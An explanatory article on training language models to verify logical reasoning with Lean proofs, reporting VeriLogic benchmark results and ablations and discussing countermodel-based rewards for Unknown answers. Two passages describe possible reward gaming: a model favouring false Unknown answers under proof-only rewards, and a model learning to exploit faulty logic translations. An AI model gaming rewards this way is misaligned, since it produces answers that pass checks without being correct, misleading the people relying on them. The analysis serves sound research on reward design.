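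Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested three models on six benchmarks, with the premises supplied as Lean formulas:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: label reward | Qwen3-8B: VeriLogic | Qwen3-4B: label reward | Qwen3-4B: VeriLogic | Llama 3.1 8B: label reward | Llama 3.1 8B: VeriLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogic | 94.7% | 96.7% | 85.7% | 92.3% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| ProofWriter | 88.0% | 96.7% | 74.3% | 94.0% | 49.3% | 60.7% |
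| FOLIO | 90.5% | 94.5% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| ProverQA | 91.0% | 95.3% | 74.3% | 82.7% | 52.7% | 62.7% |
| LogiQA | 95.7% | 96.7% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| e-SNLI | 96.3% | 99.3% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| Average | 92.7% | 96.5% | 81.0% | 90.4% | 61.1% | 67.4% |

VeriLogic beat the label reward everywhere, but the reward is only part of the reason. During the test, VeriLogic can also send a failed proof to Lean and use the error messages to repair it, up to three times. Tests of the separate parts on Qwen3-8B show how much each contributed:

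| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, without Lean formulas | 80.7% |
| Untrained, with Lean formulas | 90.0% |
| Trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Trained with the label reward | 92.7% |
| Trained with the path rewards as well | 93.7% |
| Path rewards, plus repairs during the test | 96.5% |

Label training raised the score by 2.7 points, but training with random rewards raised it by 1.9. Adding path rewards to label training gained about one more point, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions, which could be chance. Supplying the formulas and allowing repairs helped much more.

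Swapping the path rewards for H and ¬H cut accuracy to 72.8%, so these rewards affected what the model learned. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each label, so we can't tell whether training made the model better at recognizing open items or only at proving settled ones.

### Could countermodels fill the gap?

Requiring proofs for True and False but no evidence for Unknown could encourage false Unknowns. Suppose a model estimates a probability *q* that the correct answer is Unknown, and has a 60% chance of writing an acceptable proof if the answer is True or False. If True and False answers earn a reward only with a proof, attempting one earns 0.6(1 − *q*) on average, while answering Unknown earns *q*, so Unknown earns more when *q* is above 37.5%. If Unknown also required evidence that the model could produce 60% of the time, the threshold would be 50%. VeriLogic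 reduces this problem by giving some credit for a right answer without a proof.

A pair of countermodels, like the two situations that show "Ben may enter the lab" to be Unknown, could supply the missing evidence if a program checked them against the premises. VeriLogic's Unknown path could then have its own *v* term, awarded only if both situations pass the check. Partial credit for one situation would be a mistake, because even on a True item a language model can describe a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are true.

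No published system appears to reward a model for such a pair on True/False/Unknown questions, but several come close:

- *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) comes closest. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a statement was derivable from Datalog rules. One of its rewards gave 1 for either verdict with a valid certificate and nothing otherwise, and this raised the share of attempts that passed the checker. With only two verdicts, though, the task doesn't separate False from Unknown.
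- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained models to find counterexamples in mathematics, which is half of what an open item needs. They removed a condition from a proved theorem and asked for a case where the weakened claim fails, with Lean checking the proof. Successes were rare at first, so they also gave credit for proving that the case violates the removed condition, as any real counterexample must. The trained model succeeded on its first attempt 47% to 74% more often than the strongest alternative.
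- Liu and colleagues used a program called Mace4 to build both situations for FOLIO's Unknown items, and a language model then wrote explanations of why the premises leave the question open. Their models learned from these explanations, but the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only the label.

Material for such training already exists. The benchmark *LogicSkills* (2026) tests whether models can construct finite countermodels. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also used the prover Isabelle to search for countermodels to the steps that Z3 had rejected, and found them for 12,198 of 12,200. They used the countermodels to audit the verifier, not to train the model.

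Training with a solver doesn't necessarily teach a model to look for countermodels. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models on feedback from Z3, and their correct answers came to rely more on showing that a set of statements can't all be true. That kind of proof supports an answer of True or False, but an answer of Unknown requires showing that two sets of statements are each consistent.

A reward for countermodels would also depend heavily on the translation into logic. If the translation uses "has a badge" in one formula and "carries identification" in another, a language model could describe a situation in which Ana has a badge but no identification and may not enter the lab. The program would accept this countermodel, although the English premises rule it out. When a translation misses the connection between two phrases, proofs become harder to find but countermodels become easier, so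 a model trained with this reward could learn to exploit bad translations. Some open items in full first-order logic also have only infinite countermodels, which no finite table can describe.
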